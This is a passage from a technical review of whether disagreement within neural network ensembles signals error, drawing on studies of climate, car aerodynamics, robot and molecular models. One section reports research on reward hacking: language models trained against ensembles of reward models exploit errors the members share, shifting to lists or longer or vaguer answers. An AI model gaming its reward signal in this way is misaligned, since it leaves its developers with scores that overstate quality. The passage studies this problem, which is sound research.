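With simulated data, a researcher can compare the noise estimate directly with the true noise. The error of the mean should be reported separately, which was not done in the distance that Yi and Bessa used. The simulated relation should also be about as difficult to fit as the real one, because an easy relation, such as a straight line, leaves little model error to contaminate the estimate.

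For real data, the best evidence comes from repeated measurements at the same input. If the network predicts 10.1 and two measurements give 13.5 and 12.3, the average squared distance from the prediction is 8.2. Half the squared difference between the two measurements is 0.72, which does not depend on the prediction. Averaged over many pairs, half the squared difference equals the noise variance. If that average stayed near 0.72, a noise estimate near 8 would be mostly model error.

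One pair gives a very rough figure, but a user can average over pairs at different inputs. For Gaussian noise of constant variance, 100 such pairs give a standard error of 14 per cent, about the same as 100 repeats at a single input. The average checks the estimate across the whole range of inputs, but a precise check at any one input needs repeats there.

The repeats must vary everything that the model does not receive as an input. If a model predicts blood pressure from age and weight, measuring one patient twice captures instrument error but not the differences between patients of the same age and weight. Those differences are part of the noise for this model, so repeats on one patient would make a correct noise estimate look too high. The user would need to measure different patients with the same recorded age and weight.

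## Whether the spread grows when inputs are unfamiliar or the world has changed

Many users want the spread mainly as a warning, and can tolerate a spread of the wrong size as long as it rises when the model is about to fail. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) lists several robot control methods that depend on this. Some stop planning ahead when ensemble members disagree, some penalise plans that lead to disagreement, and some veto the action.

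Distribution shift, one of the five sources of epistemic uncertainty described earlier, takes two forms. In covariate shift, the inputs are unlike the training data. In concept shift, familiar inputs now lead to different outcomes.

The spread cannot respond to a pure concept shift, because each trained network is a fixed function of its input and the same input always gives the same spread. In the earlier braking example, five networks that receive only the car's speed might all predict 14 metres at 50 kilometres per hour. On a wet road the car needs 20 metres, but the networks still predict 14, so the spread stays small. If they also received a camera image of the road, the wet surface would make the input unfamiliar, and the spread could rise. Whether the spread can reveal a change in the world therefore depends partly on what the networks receive as input.

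### Unfamiliar climates, cars and movements

The spread worked well as a warning sign in a study of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks on simulated climate data for a four-class classification task, predicting the state of the Pacific up to 24 months ahead. They measured the spread as the variance of the predicted probabilities. They trained one ensemble on the years 1850 to 1949, another on 1850 to 2024, and a third on 1850 to 2098, which included most of a simulated century of strong warming.

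From about 2040, the spread and the prediction loss both rose, and they rose more in the two ensembles that had not been trained on the later climate. The noise estimate, here the average entropy of the members' forecasts, did not rise in this way. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, it fell slightly even as the forecasts got worse. In this case the spread contained information that the noise estimate lacked, unlike in the image experiments of Abe and colleagues. McAfee and Barnes reproduced their main findings with ensembles of ten networks, so the result does not require a hundred.

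The spread was a poorer guide to how much worse a particular forecast would be. It rose most for forecasts a few months ahead, while the loss rose proportionally more for forecasts five to ten months ahead. Forecasts that started from La Niña, the cool phase, worsened most, but their spread rose about as much as that of the others.

A regression study of car aerodynamics gave a more mixed result. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to predict air pressure and friction on a car's surface. All the training cars were fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The test cars included 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estate cars, which have a much blunter rear. The table compares each unfamiliar style with the fastbacks. Its first column gives the probability that the average standard deviation between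 the networks' predictions was higher for a random car of that style than for a random fastback, so 0.5 is chance.

| Body style | Probability of a higher spread | Growth in pressure error | Growth in the members' standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback | 0.56 | 1.04 times | 1.01 times |
| Estate | 0.88 | 1.35 times | 1.11 times |

The ensemble detected estate cars better than a Gaussian process (0.72) or Monte Carlo dropout (0.65) did. It could barely distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks, but this mattered little because its predictions were almost as accurate for notchbacks. The result for estate cars is more serious, because the error grew by 35 per cent and the standard deviation by only 11 per cent. Multiplying every spread by a constant cannot correct this, because the standard deviation would still grow by 11 per cent.

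A spread used as an alarm should also pick out the worst predictions among unfamiliar cases, but it can fail completely at this. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, studied predictors of a simulated running robot. A fixed image encoder, a network trained earlier on other pictures, turned each camera image into a list of numbers called features. Five predictors with different starting weights then forecast the features that would follow a series of actions.

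The rank correlation between the predictors' disagreement and their error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 (95 per cent interval −0.029 to 0.080) when the actions were random. In a follow-up, Vakalis separately varied how unusual the starting situation and the actions were, and the correlation weakened as either became more unusual. The predicted features also moved towards the training data, where one would expect the predictors to agree, but the study does not establish that this caused the failure.

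The result does not hold for every model. Vakalis tested two other kinds of learned simulator, with three training runs each, on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar situations. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.776 for one and 0.417 for the other. Adding a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for the five original predictors but slightly worsened it for both of the other models.

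Models can agree completely even when an input is unfamiliar. In Young's two-region problem, fully trained ensemble members all gave even odds in the region missing from their data.

### A slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak tested a change in the physical world, using a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a floor. They used a published design in which the same kind of fixed encoder turns each image into features, and a predictor forecasts the features of the next image. The predictor receives the last three images, the planned action, and the pusher's own position and velocity. It must infer the block's position and movement from the images. They trained three such predictors on resampled sets of 4,000 recorded episodes.

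An error in the features has no obvious physical meaning, so they also trained a small network to predict the block's position from the features. This let them measure the error as a distance in pixels. The frame is 512 pixels wide and the block is 120 pixels across.

Under ordinary conditions, the spread was a useful indicator of error in one-step predictions. Its rank correlation with the physical error was 0.56, or 0.41 after controlling for how far the block had moved. A planner usually needs forecasts further ahead, which are made by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Over these imagined sequences, the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step.

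They then ran 200 pairs of simulations with the same starting positions and actions, and changed something partway through one run of each pair. The predictors still received real images at every step, so their inputs could reflect the change. The table gives the average ratio between the changed run and the unchanged one.

| Change | Physical error | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 0.77 |
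| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels, at the moment it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | 1.04 | 1.13 |

The shove could not affect the spread immediately because it had not yet appeared in the images. Two steps later, when it had appeared, the spread was 0.74 times its usual value. The change in lighting raised the spread more than any change in friction did, even though it did not affect the physics. The ratio of 1.04 reflects the position-reading network's response to a differently lit image.

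Here the spread was worse than chance at detecting changes. A threshold that flagged 5 per cent of unchanged runs flagged 2 per cent of the runs on the slippery floor and 3 per cent of those with a shove.

The block's movement does not explain why the spread fell on the slippery floor. In ordinary runs the spread rises with movement, with a rank correlation of 0.57, and the block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, which should have raised the spread. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, the spread fell in every group, by between 14 and 45 per cent. They applied the same check to a separate test with several fixed levels of friction. There the spread fell as friction rose, but mostly because the block moved less, so they did not count the result as evidence.

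### Evidence that no member uses

The predictors might have failed because the encoder discarded the evidence of the slippery floor. To test this, Khan and Šiljak trained a classifier on the features of three consecutive images. Given a random pair of examples, one from a slippery floor and one from a normal floor, it ranked them correctly with probability 0.77, so the features contained evidence of the change. For the change in friction, the probability was only 0.60, compared with 0.88 for a classifier that used the raw images, so the encoder had lost much of that evidence.

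They then replaced the two earlier images in the predictors' input with copies of the current one, which removed all sign of movement. On the slippery floor, this changed the predictors' error by less than 3 per cent, even though accurate prediction there depended on the block's movement. Replacing the earlier images with images from a different run raised the error by 6 to 65 per cent and the spread by about a quarter. The predictors therefore used the content of the earlier images but not the block's movement between them. A fully trained predictor released by the design's original developers did not use the movement either.

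The reason is in the training data. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current image and the planned action almost determine the next image. Friction also never varied. A predictor could therefore fit the data very well without learning to use the block's movement. None of the three members learned to use it, so it could not make their predictions differ.

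This diagnosis explains why the spread didn't rise, but it doesn't explain why the spread fell. Perhaps all three predictors had learned that a block stays still once the pusher leaves it. On a slippery floor, more blocks slide away from the pusher, and the predictors would then agree on a wrong forecast. Khan and Šiljak did not test this explanation.

Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not solve the problem, because different starting weights cannot supply information that no member uses. This is convincing for seeds but less so for diversity in general, since members with different encoders, or trained with different floors, might learn to use the movement. They expect training with varied friction to fix this case, but point out that the next change may involve something else that was constant in training.

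They also describe the slippery floor as concept shift, which is only partly right. The classifier could detect the change in the inputs, so those inputs would have been unfamiliar to a predictor that used movement. Whether the example is concept shift or unfamiliar input therefore depends on what the members have learned to use.

The experiment covers only one task and three members, which received about 5 per cent as much training as the released predictor. The position-reading network had a typical error of 4.8 pixels, not far below the predictors' own 7.9, but correcting for that error made the effect of the slippery floor larger, raising the ratio from 2.79 to 3.04. Three members give a very rough estimate of the spread at any single step, but the ratios average over 200 pairs of runs, and every pair of members showed the same pattern.

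### Errors that all members share

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses shared errors in reward models mathematically. A reward model is a regressor that scores a language model's answers, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers use the scores to train the language model or to select the best of several answers.

Let q be the true quality of an answer. Member j gives it the score

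rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where c is an error that all J members share and uⱼ is the member's own error. If the members' own errors are independent of each other and of c, with variance v, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + v/J

expected spread = v (J − 1)/J

Like bias, the shared error does not appear in the spread, and averaging does not reduce it. If Var(c) is 4 and v is 1, five members have an expected spread of 0.8, but the error of their average has a variance of 4.2.

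No other calculation from the scores can reveal the shared error either. Suppose five reward models score an answer 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. These scores are consistent with a true quality of 7, in which case the models share no error, and with a true quality of 3, in which case they share an error of 4. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

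Choosing the highest-scoring answer makes the problem worse, because the search favours answers whose scores are too high. If the average score's error has variance V and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the selected answer's expected overstatement is at most

√(2V ln K)

where K is the number of answers. For 32 answers and the variance of 4.2 above, the limit is 5.4. Without the shared error, V would be 0.2 and the limit would be 1.2.

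### Ensembles of reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of making the members of a reward model ensemble differ. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The five members of an ensemble either had different pretraining seeds or shared a pretrained model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

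Eisenstein and colleagues compared 25 reward models that had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. The models disagreed more about answers that a language model had produced to score highly with one of them, especially if their pretraining seeds differed. The researchers also used reward models to choose among candidate summaries. The chosen summary beat an ordinary one 90 per cent of the time with an ensemble whose pretraining seeds differed, 87.3 per cent with one whose fine-tuning seeds differed and 85.3 per cent with a single model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors, but a separate language model also rated the ensembles higher than single models.

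The pretraining seed controlled the usual random choices and also which part of a large text collection each model learned from, so some of the benefit may come from different data.

Penalising disagreement by subtracting the members' standard deviation from their average score worked about as well as the plain average, which was usually the best method or close to it. One reason is that all the members made some of the same mistakes. After training against the ensemble, a chatbot wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from the data, where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong way.

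*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result by proving that, as more models with a shared bias are added to an ensemble, the language model trained on the ensemble converges to the best one under the biased average score.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how independent errors become when judges, which are language models that grade answers, are trained with different seeds. The errors of two judges that differed only in training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge increased the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11.

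Some developers reduce computation by giving the members even more in common. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share one language model and together add only 20,480 trainable weights. They still scored the same answers differently, which the paper interprets as meaningful variation in learned preferences. But this does not show that the models disagree more where their scores are wrong. Members that share features also cannot disagree about anything the features leave out. Singh found this weakness in RWM-U, whose five members share 89 per cent of their weights.

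Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles in practice, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answers came from a small language model that was usually wrong, and only 44 problems had a correct answer among the 32. The average score selected a correct answer for 12 problems and a rule that penalised disagreement did so for 13, so the spread contributed almost nothing to the choice. Averaging five models still improved on single reward models, raising the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and reducing the overstatement of quality.

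In a separate test by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. For J models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent models is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), so a value of 1.5 implies a correlation of about 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured the errors against another reward model, and any mistake in that model looks like an error that all four share.

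### Agreement among simulated survey respondents

Models from different companies also share errors. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) asked six language models from four families to answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly more than ten percentage points from the real survey result. These models differ in much more than a random seed, so one would expect them to share fewer errors than the members of a deep ensemble, which have the same design and training data.

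Even so, 58 per cent of the variance of their errors was common to all six. Disagreement was a moderately good sign that an estimate of the share of people in one country who would choose an answer was invalid. An invalid estimate had more disagreement than a valid one with probability 0.71. For estimates of the difference between two countries, the probability was 0.87.

Errors are easier to detect in the difference between countries because part of the error the models share cancels. Suppose the models overstate support for a policy by 15 points in both France and Japan. Both estimates are wrong, and the models may agree on them, but the estimated difference is unaffected. About 65 per cent of the shared error was the same in every country. A larger share of the error left in a comparison therefore comes from errors on which the models differ, which disagreement can detect.

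To check this explanation, Zerhoudi used seven countries to estimate the constant error for each question, then subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but the disagreement did not change, as the formula for a shared error predicts. Subtracting the same number from all six estimates leaves the differences between them the same.

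Even for comparisons between countries, low disagreement did not guarantee that a comparison was valid. Zerhoudi simulated sending the 20 per cent of comparisons with the most disagreement to human respondents. Among the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, 54.8 per cent were still invalid, down from 63.7 per cent. Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding which comparisons to check first, but a researcher could not safely trust the rest unchecked.

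### How to test the alarm before relying on it

A user should make the change they are worried about where they can measure the outcome, and check whether the spread rises with the error. Tangsali and colleagues also advise testing on both deliberately shifted and ordinary cases. A high correlation between spread and error on ordinary test data is not enough, because the pushing-task predictors had that correlation and still failed on the slippery floor.

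The best comparison uses pairs of cases that are identical except for the change. The user sets a threshold on the spread so that, for example, 5 per cent of ordinary cases trigger the alarm, then counts how many changed cases do. The test should also include a harmless change, such as different lighting. If it triggers the alarm more often than the dangerous change, the spread is responding to appearance. The outcomes must come from measurements or a trusted simulator, not from a similar model, which might share the members' errors.

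If the alarm fails, the checks that Khan and Šiljak used can show why. If a classifier cannot distinguish changed from unchanged inputs, this suggests that the members lack the necessary information, and the user should look for another sensor or input. If the classifier succeeds, the user can remove the relevant evidence from the inputs and see whether the predictions change. If they stay the same, the members are not using that evidence. The remedy is then to vary the missing factor in training or redesign the model, and adding seeds will not help.

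No one can test every possible change in advance, but where outcomes arrive quickly, a user can also compare each prediction with what happened. In the pushing task, the gap between predicted and observed features doubled on the slippery floor. Checking this gap also detected 85 per cent of the large shoves as they happened, with the same 5 per cent rate of false alarms. This check needs no ensemble and can detect errors that all members share. But it requires the outcome, so it cannot prevent the first mistake or help with a forecast whose outcome will not be known for years.

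## Whether error bars built from the spread can be trusted

The spread can serve as an alarm if it is larger where the error is larger, but an error bar must also have the right size. An engineer who plans for "180 millimetres, give or take 5" needs the typical error to be about 5 millimetres. A spread that ranks every prediction correctly by error can still be ten times too small.

### Ranking and size

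Error bars use the square root of the spread, which is a standard deviation and has the same units as the error. Suppose an ensemble's predictions for four inputs are wrong by 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the standard deviations between its members are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The standard deviations rank the errors perfectly, with a rank correlation of 1, but every error is ten times its standard deviation. A second ensemble with the same errors and a standard deviation of 2.7 at every input would have error bars of about the right size on average, but they would not rank the errors at all. Multiplying the first ensemble's standard deviations by ten corrects them, but no constant can correct the second ensemble's, because they would all still be equal.

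Coverage, the fraction of errors that fall within the error bars, tests whether the bars are the right size. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution with the stated standard deviation, 68 per cent of them are within one standard deviation and 95 per cent within about two. Lower coverage means the intervals are too narrow.

Another measure is the error-to-spread ratio, the mean absolute error divided by the mean stated standard deviation. For calibrated Gaussian predictions the ratio is about 0.80, because a Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ has a mean absolute value of σ√(2/π). A ratio of 1 therefore means that the standard deviations should be 25 per cent larger. In the example of the first ensemble, the ratio is 10.

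Coverage can be low even when the models are unbiased, for two reasons. First, if the outcomes are noisy, an interval needs the noise estimate as well as the spread. The spread alone can be enough only where the same input always gives the same outcome, as in most engineering simulations. Second, a small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Suppose the outcome and the members' predictions all come from the same Gaussian distribution. An interval of 1.96 estimated standard deviations around the members' mean would then contain the outcome only 85 per cent of the time with five members, and about 90 per cent with ten, instead of the intended 95. Ensemble size alone does not explain much larger shortfalls.

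### A robot simulator with a good ranking and the wrong size

Singh tested separately how well the spread ranks errors and how well it matches their size in RWM-U, the learned simulator of a four-legged robot. The released data contain ten 20-second recordings, which Singh divided into 20 separate trajectories of 400 steps. The simulator received the true states for the first 32 steps and forecast the rest from its own predictions. Its developers use forecasts of 100 steps, or two seconds, to train a walking program, and they reduce the program's reward where the spread suggests the simulator is unreliable.

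The spread ranked the errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over the first 100 forecast steps. Part of this correlation arises because errors and spread both grow with time, so a simple count of the steps would also rank the errors. The spread still did better than the step count at every forecast length from eight steps up. On 70 shorter stretches, it also did better than the size of the predicted movement, which likewise needs no ensemble, although a planned test on whole trajectories was inconclusive.

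The error bars were far too narrow. Only 4.6 per cent of the errors over 100 steps were within one standard deviation, instead of the intended 68 per cent. Singh identified three problems that affect the spread at different points in the forecast.

The spread was already too small at the first step, when the model had just received the true state and no errors could have built up. Coverage was 16 per cent, and the error was 8.3 times the stated standard deviation. Every other ensemble that Singh measured at one step also had too little spread. Five independently trained networks came closest, with a mean squared error 2.6 times what their spread implied, though this comparison used only four trajectories. Errors shared by all members would make the error larger than the spread implies, and so would noise in the recorded states. RWM-U's noise estimate could not make up the difference, because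 a faulty loss had driven it almost to zero.

The second problem is that RWM-U's members share a trunk, a recurrent network that condenses the robot's history into a list of numbers, and this limits how their predictions can differ. When Singh trained separate networks, the error-to-spread ratio at 100 steps improved by a factor of 1.8 on unseen recordings, and coverage rose by 6 percentage points. But the separate networks had 3.5 times as many weights in total, and a comparison at equal size was too small to confirm the improvement.

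Third, the released code averages the five predictions after every step and gives all the members this average as their next input, which erases the earlier differences between them. If each member made an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 at every step, and these errors persisted, the predictions of members that followed their own outputs would have a standard deviation of 10 after 100 steps. With the shared average as input, the standard deviation would still be only 1, even though the average had drifted.

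Singh then let each member follow its own predictions, and coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, this closed about three quarters of the gap between error and spread, comparable to reducing a ratio from 16 to 2. The remaining gap still left coverage at half its intended value.

These results do not show whether the walking program would perform worse, because Singh did not train one. The program's penalty may only need to reflect the error of a single step, and a larger penalty weight could compensate for a spread that is too small by a constant factor.

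### What rescaling repaired

The simplest remedy is to multiply every standard deviation by a factor that restores the intended coverage. For RWM-U the factor needed was 6.6 at the first step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368, so no single factor works for every forecast length. Singh fitted a separate factor for each length on nine recordings, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this with each of the ten held out in turn.

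Coverage at one standard deviation was within ten percentage points of the expected 68 per cent at every forecast length. At two standard deviations, coverage over 100 steps was 84 per cent instead of the expected 95. The errors had heavier tails than a Gaussian, so a scaling factor that suited typical errors left too many large errors outside the interval.

The released model may have been trained on these recordings, so Singh repeated the test with new models and recordings not used to train them. Average coverage at 100 steps was 67 per cent, almost exactly on target, because intervals that were too wide offset others that were too narrow. The factors passed only 72 of 180 individual tests, each on one held-out stretch at one forecast length.

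### Error bars in engineering simulations

Engineers train networks to replace slow simulations, and two studies from 2026 measured the coverage of ensembles of these networks. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* trained ten networks on 85 simulations to predict how far a point on a steel bumper beam moves in a crash, given the thicknesses of the beam's two parts. The table shows how often the simulated displacement was within two standard deviations of the ensemble mean, at 101 moments in each of five further simulations.

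| Test design | Coverage | Average width of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% | 2.4 mm |
| 37 | 6% | 3.7 mm |
| 83 | 65% | 10.0 mm |
| 5 | 67% | 11.1 mm |
| 33 | 67% | 11.1 mm |

Average coverage was 42.2 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent that ten members could give under ideal conditions. Nine of the networks had test errors between 2.45 and 2.50 per cent, and on designs 16 and 37 they gave nearly the same wrong answer. The tenth had trained badly and had an error of 6.69 per cent. The paper attributes the wider bands for the other three designs to this network. If so, even the modest coverage on those designs depended on a failed training run. Those three designs also have one part slightly thicker than the stated limit of 2.6 millimetres, so the networks may have disagreed partly because the designs were unfamiliar.

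The error bands from a single network with dropout contained the true position at every moment and averaged 13.75 millimetres. The paper calls this well calibrated, but five simulations are too few to distinguish 95 per cent coverage from 100 per cent. The 505 time points add little evidence, because an error at one moment usually continues into the next. The network's predictions were also less accurate than the ensemble's.

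The car aerodynamics study by Tangsali and colleagues had a larger test set. On 100 new fastbacks, the body style in the training data, the five-network ensemble's 95 per cent intervals covered 68 per cent of the simulated values, and the errors were typically three times the stated size. As in the robot simulator, the standard deviation was better for ranking the errors than for estimating their size. Within each car, the rank correlation between the standard deviation and the error at points on the surface averaged 0.55.

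Engineers often need a total such as the car's drag, and its error bar can be wrong even when the error bars at every point are correct. Tangsali and colleagues first added up the variances at all surface points as if the errors were independent. They then calculated the drag separately from each network's prediction and took the standard deviation of the five results. This second standard deviation was 15 to 22 times as large as the first, because a network that predicts too high a value at one point tends to do the same at neighbouring points. The uncertainty in the drag still did not consistently follow the actual errors.

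The spread can also fail to rank predictions well by their error. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) tested four networks that predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. After adjusting for the number of atoms, they found a rank correlation of only 0.229 between spread and error over 3.76 million molecules.

### What a stated confidence deserves

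A large spread is enough to reject a narrow interval from a single network. In the earlier example of input B, the five networks' 95 per cent intervals were about 5 to 9, 10 to 14, 7 to 11, 12 to 16 and 6 to 10. No outcome can fall in more than three of these, so at least two must miss it, and the average coverage of the five intervals is at most 60 per cent. This argument is arithmetic, like the identity that makes the spread a lower bound on the members' average squared error, so it holds whatever the spread measures.

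A user can check a single network's narrow interval by training a few more networks from different seeds. If their predictions are far apart compared with that interval, it was too narrow. The ensemble's interval, which includes the disagreement between networks, may still be sound.

A small spread shows that the prediction did not depend on an unusual seed, but it does not rule out error from bias or data variance. The networks for bumper designs 16 and 37 had a small spread and were wrong nearly all the time. How far a user can trust agreement depends on how often the ensemble's members agree and are still wrong, which can only be measured by comparing predictions with outcomes. If 90 per cent of held-out predictions with a similarly small spread were accurate enough for the user's purpose, then 90 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next prediction of the same kind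 will be too.

The noise estimate and the spread together can help the user decide what to do next. In the table, each is "high" or "low" relative to the error the user can tolerate, preferably after its size has been corrected on held-out data.

| Noise estimate | Spread | Usual explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The outcome varies and the networks agree on its average | Accept the noise |
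| Low | High | The data near this input do not determine the prediction | Collect more data near this input |
| High | High | Noise and model error are mixed together | Collect different data |
| Low | Low | The networks have learned the relation, or they share an error | Check for shared error |

When the estimated noise is high and the spread is low, as at input A, a user can usually rely on the wide interval, even if some of the estimated noise is model error. The user should check the noise estimate with repeated measurements before giving up on a better model.

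More data help most where the noise is low and the spread is high. If the noise variance is 1, the average of ten outcomes at one input has a variance of 0.1. The new examples must come from near that input, since examples from regions that the training data already cover well would not reduce the spread there.

If the noise variance were 16, the same precision would require 160 outcomes. The high noise estimate is also doubtful when the spread is high, because it may include model error. A more precise instrument, repeated measurements, or a new input that explains some of the variation would be better than more examples of the same kind.

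When the estimates of noise and model uncertainty are both low, the stated confidence is greatest and a hidden error does the most damage. Both can also be low because conditions have changed, as on the slippery floor that Khan and Šiljak simulated. The user should compare predictions with real outcomes in the region concerned. If there are none, a model of a different kind, or one trained on different data, is a better check than training more copies of the same model from different random seeds.

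### Checking and correcting the intervals with outcomes

The basic check is to calculate the percentage of held-out outcomes that fall inside their intervals. With 100 independent outcomes and a true coverage of 95 per cent, this percentage has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Measurements from the same simulation or recording are not independent, so the sample size used to judge precision should be the number of simulations or recordings.

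Average coverage can hide failures in particular kinds of case. Tangsali and colleagues also tested a Gaussian process on seven simulated car crashes. After rescaling, its 95 per cent intervals covered 93.3 per cent of the displacements at selected points. But in two of the crashes, its errors were 3.5 times as large as in the others, while its predicted uncertainty was the same. Measuring coverage separately for each kind of case, and for low and high spreads, makes such failures easier to find.

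If the error bars are the wrong size, the user can rescale them by a fitted factor. To find the factor, Tangsali and colleagues divided each held-out error by its stated standard deviation, squared the ratios, averaged them and took the square root. Suppose five errors are 2, −3, 1, 6 and −4 and the stated standard deviations are 1, 1, 0.5, 2 and 2. The ratios are 2, −3, 2, 3 and −2, and their squares average 6. The factor is √6, or about 2.45, so a stated standard deviation of 2 becomes 4.9. In practice, a factor fitted to only five errors would be very imprecise.

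For the car ensemble, scaling factors of 2.6 to 3.4 fitted on 100 fastbacks raised coverage on 100 other fastbacks from 68 to 95.4 per cent. A common factor cannot improve a poor ranking of predictions by uncertainty. When outcomes are noisy, a single factor for the total variance also cannot correct both the noise estimate and the spread if they are wrong by different amounts.

### Conformal prediction

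Rescaling with the average squared ratio still assumes a Gaussian shape when it turns a standard deviation into a 95 per cent interval, and the correction for RWM-U failed at that step. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption by counting scores from examples the user has set aside. Each score is an absolute error divided by its stated standard deviation, and the user sorts the scores from smallest to largest.

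With 19 such examples and a target of 95 per cent, the user takes the 19th smallest score, q, which is the largest, because 95 per cent of 20 (19 + 1) is 19. The interval for a new input is the prediction plus or minus q times the stated standard deviation for that input. If q is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 2, the interval extends 6.4 either side of the prediction.

The guarantee requires the 19 examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The new example's score then has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, and otherwise the outcome is inside the interval. For n examples, coverage is at least the target and, if no scores are tied, exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). This holds for any distribution of errors and any model.

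Successive steps of a robot's movement are not exchangeable, so Singh treats each recording as a single example. Nine recordings are then enough to guarantee coverage between 68 and 78 per cent. Guaranteeing 95 per cent coverage with an interval of finite width takes at least 19 recordings.

The guarantee also applies only on average over inputs. It would hold even if the spread were useless. For example, a spread with the same value everywhere would give equally wide intervals for easy and difficult inputs. Conformal prediction corrects the overall size of the intervals, but their relative widths still depend on the spread. If the spread ranks inputs well by difficulty, the intervals can be narrower where the model is accurate.

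### Models that predict the error directly

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) proposes training a second model to predict the first model's squared error on held-out examples, then subtracting the noise variance. The result estimates (f(x) − μ(x))², the squared gap between the truth and the first model's prediction, which includes the bias that the spread omits. The second model can take the spread as an input, so it can learn that a certain spread usually goes with a much larger error.

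The subtraction requires a noise estimate that is free of model error. Suppose the true noise variance at input A is 4 and the ensemble mean is wrong by 2.9. The expected squared error is 4 + 2.9² = 12.41, and subtracting 4 leaves the correct 8.41. But a variance output that fits the outcomes as well as possible would be at least 12.41, and subtracting that would leave nothing. Where no clean noise estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues treat the whole predicted error as an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. The user also has to update the error model whenever the main model trains on new data, because the main model's errors shrink near those data.

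Mehdi and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal features of one molecular network to predict whether the network's error would be below 1.64 kilocalories per mole, a simpler target than the size of the error. The classifier was right for 71.6 per cent of the 3.76 million test molecules. It was at least 90 per cent confident about 24 per cent of the molecules, and it was right for 93.2 per cent of those.

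Labelling molecules unreliable when the four-network ensemble's spread was above its median, and reliable otherwise, was right for only 57.6 per cent of them. Labelling half the molecules unreliable at random would have been right for 50 per cent, so the spread contained some information. Labelling every molecule reliable would have been right for 60 per cent, but the median rule was at a disadvantage in that comparison because it had to label half the molecules unreliable when only 40 per cent were. The classifier, which had learned from actual errors, was much more informative than the spread.

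*Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, 2026) combines error prediction with conformal rescaling for models of inorganic crystals. One method predicts a variance, and another uses the disagreement between many output layers on a shared network. On crystals from the same database as the training data, both had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with the error. Stated and actual coverage differed by about one percentage point, averaged over all confidence levels.

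### After a change in the data source

These good results came from test data that resembled the data used for the correction. If errors doubled in a new setting while the stated standard deviations stayed the same, a correctly rescaled 95 per cent interval would cover 67 per cent of outcomes. The conformal guarantee fails too, because the new examples are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

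A fitted factor may still work on different data, by luck or because the change is mild. The car ensemble's factors were fitted only on fastbacks, yet coverage was 94.7 per cent for both notchbacks and estate cars. This is surprising for estate cars, because their pressure errors had grown much more than the spread. However, coverage weights every surface point equally and averages pressure with three measures of friction, for which accuracy had changed little. A few large pressure errors would therefore hardly affect coverage, although they could matter a great deal to an engineer.

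The same kind of correction failed for aircraft wings. Tangsali and colleagues fitted correction factors for a Gaussian process and a dropout network at ordinary angles to the airflow, then tested them at steeper and shallower angles. At those angles, the errors were typically 4.7 times the stated size for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for the dropout network. They did not test an ensemble on this problem.

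Error predictors have the same weakness. Schmid and colleagues applied theirs, without retraining, to seven datasets of molecules attached to surfaces. Some predictions ranked the errors well, with a correlation of up to 0.76, but others tended to rank larger errors below smaller ones. For some methods, stated and actual coverage differed by more than 35 percentage points on average, out of a possible 50. Training on more varied crystals and using better features reduced the number of datasets with reversed rankings from three or four to one. Mehdi and colleagues also warn that their classifier becomes less reliable for chemistry absent from its training data.

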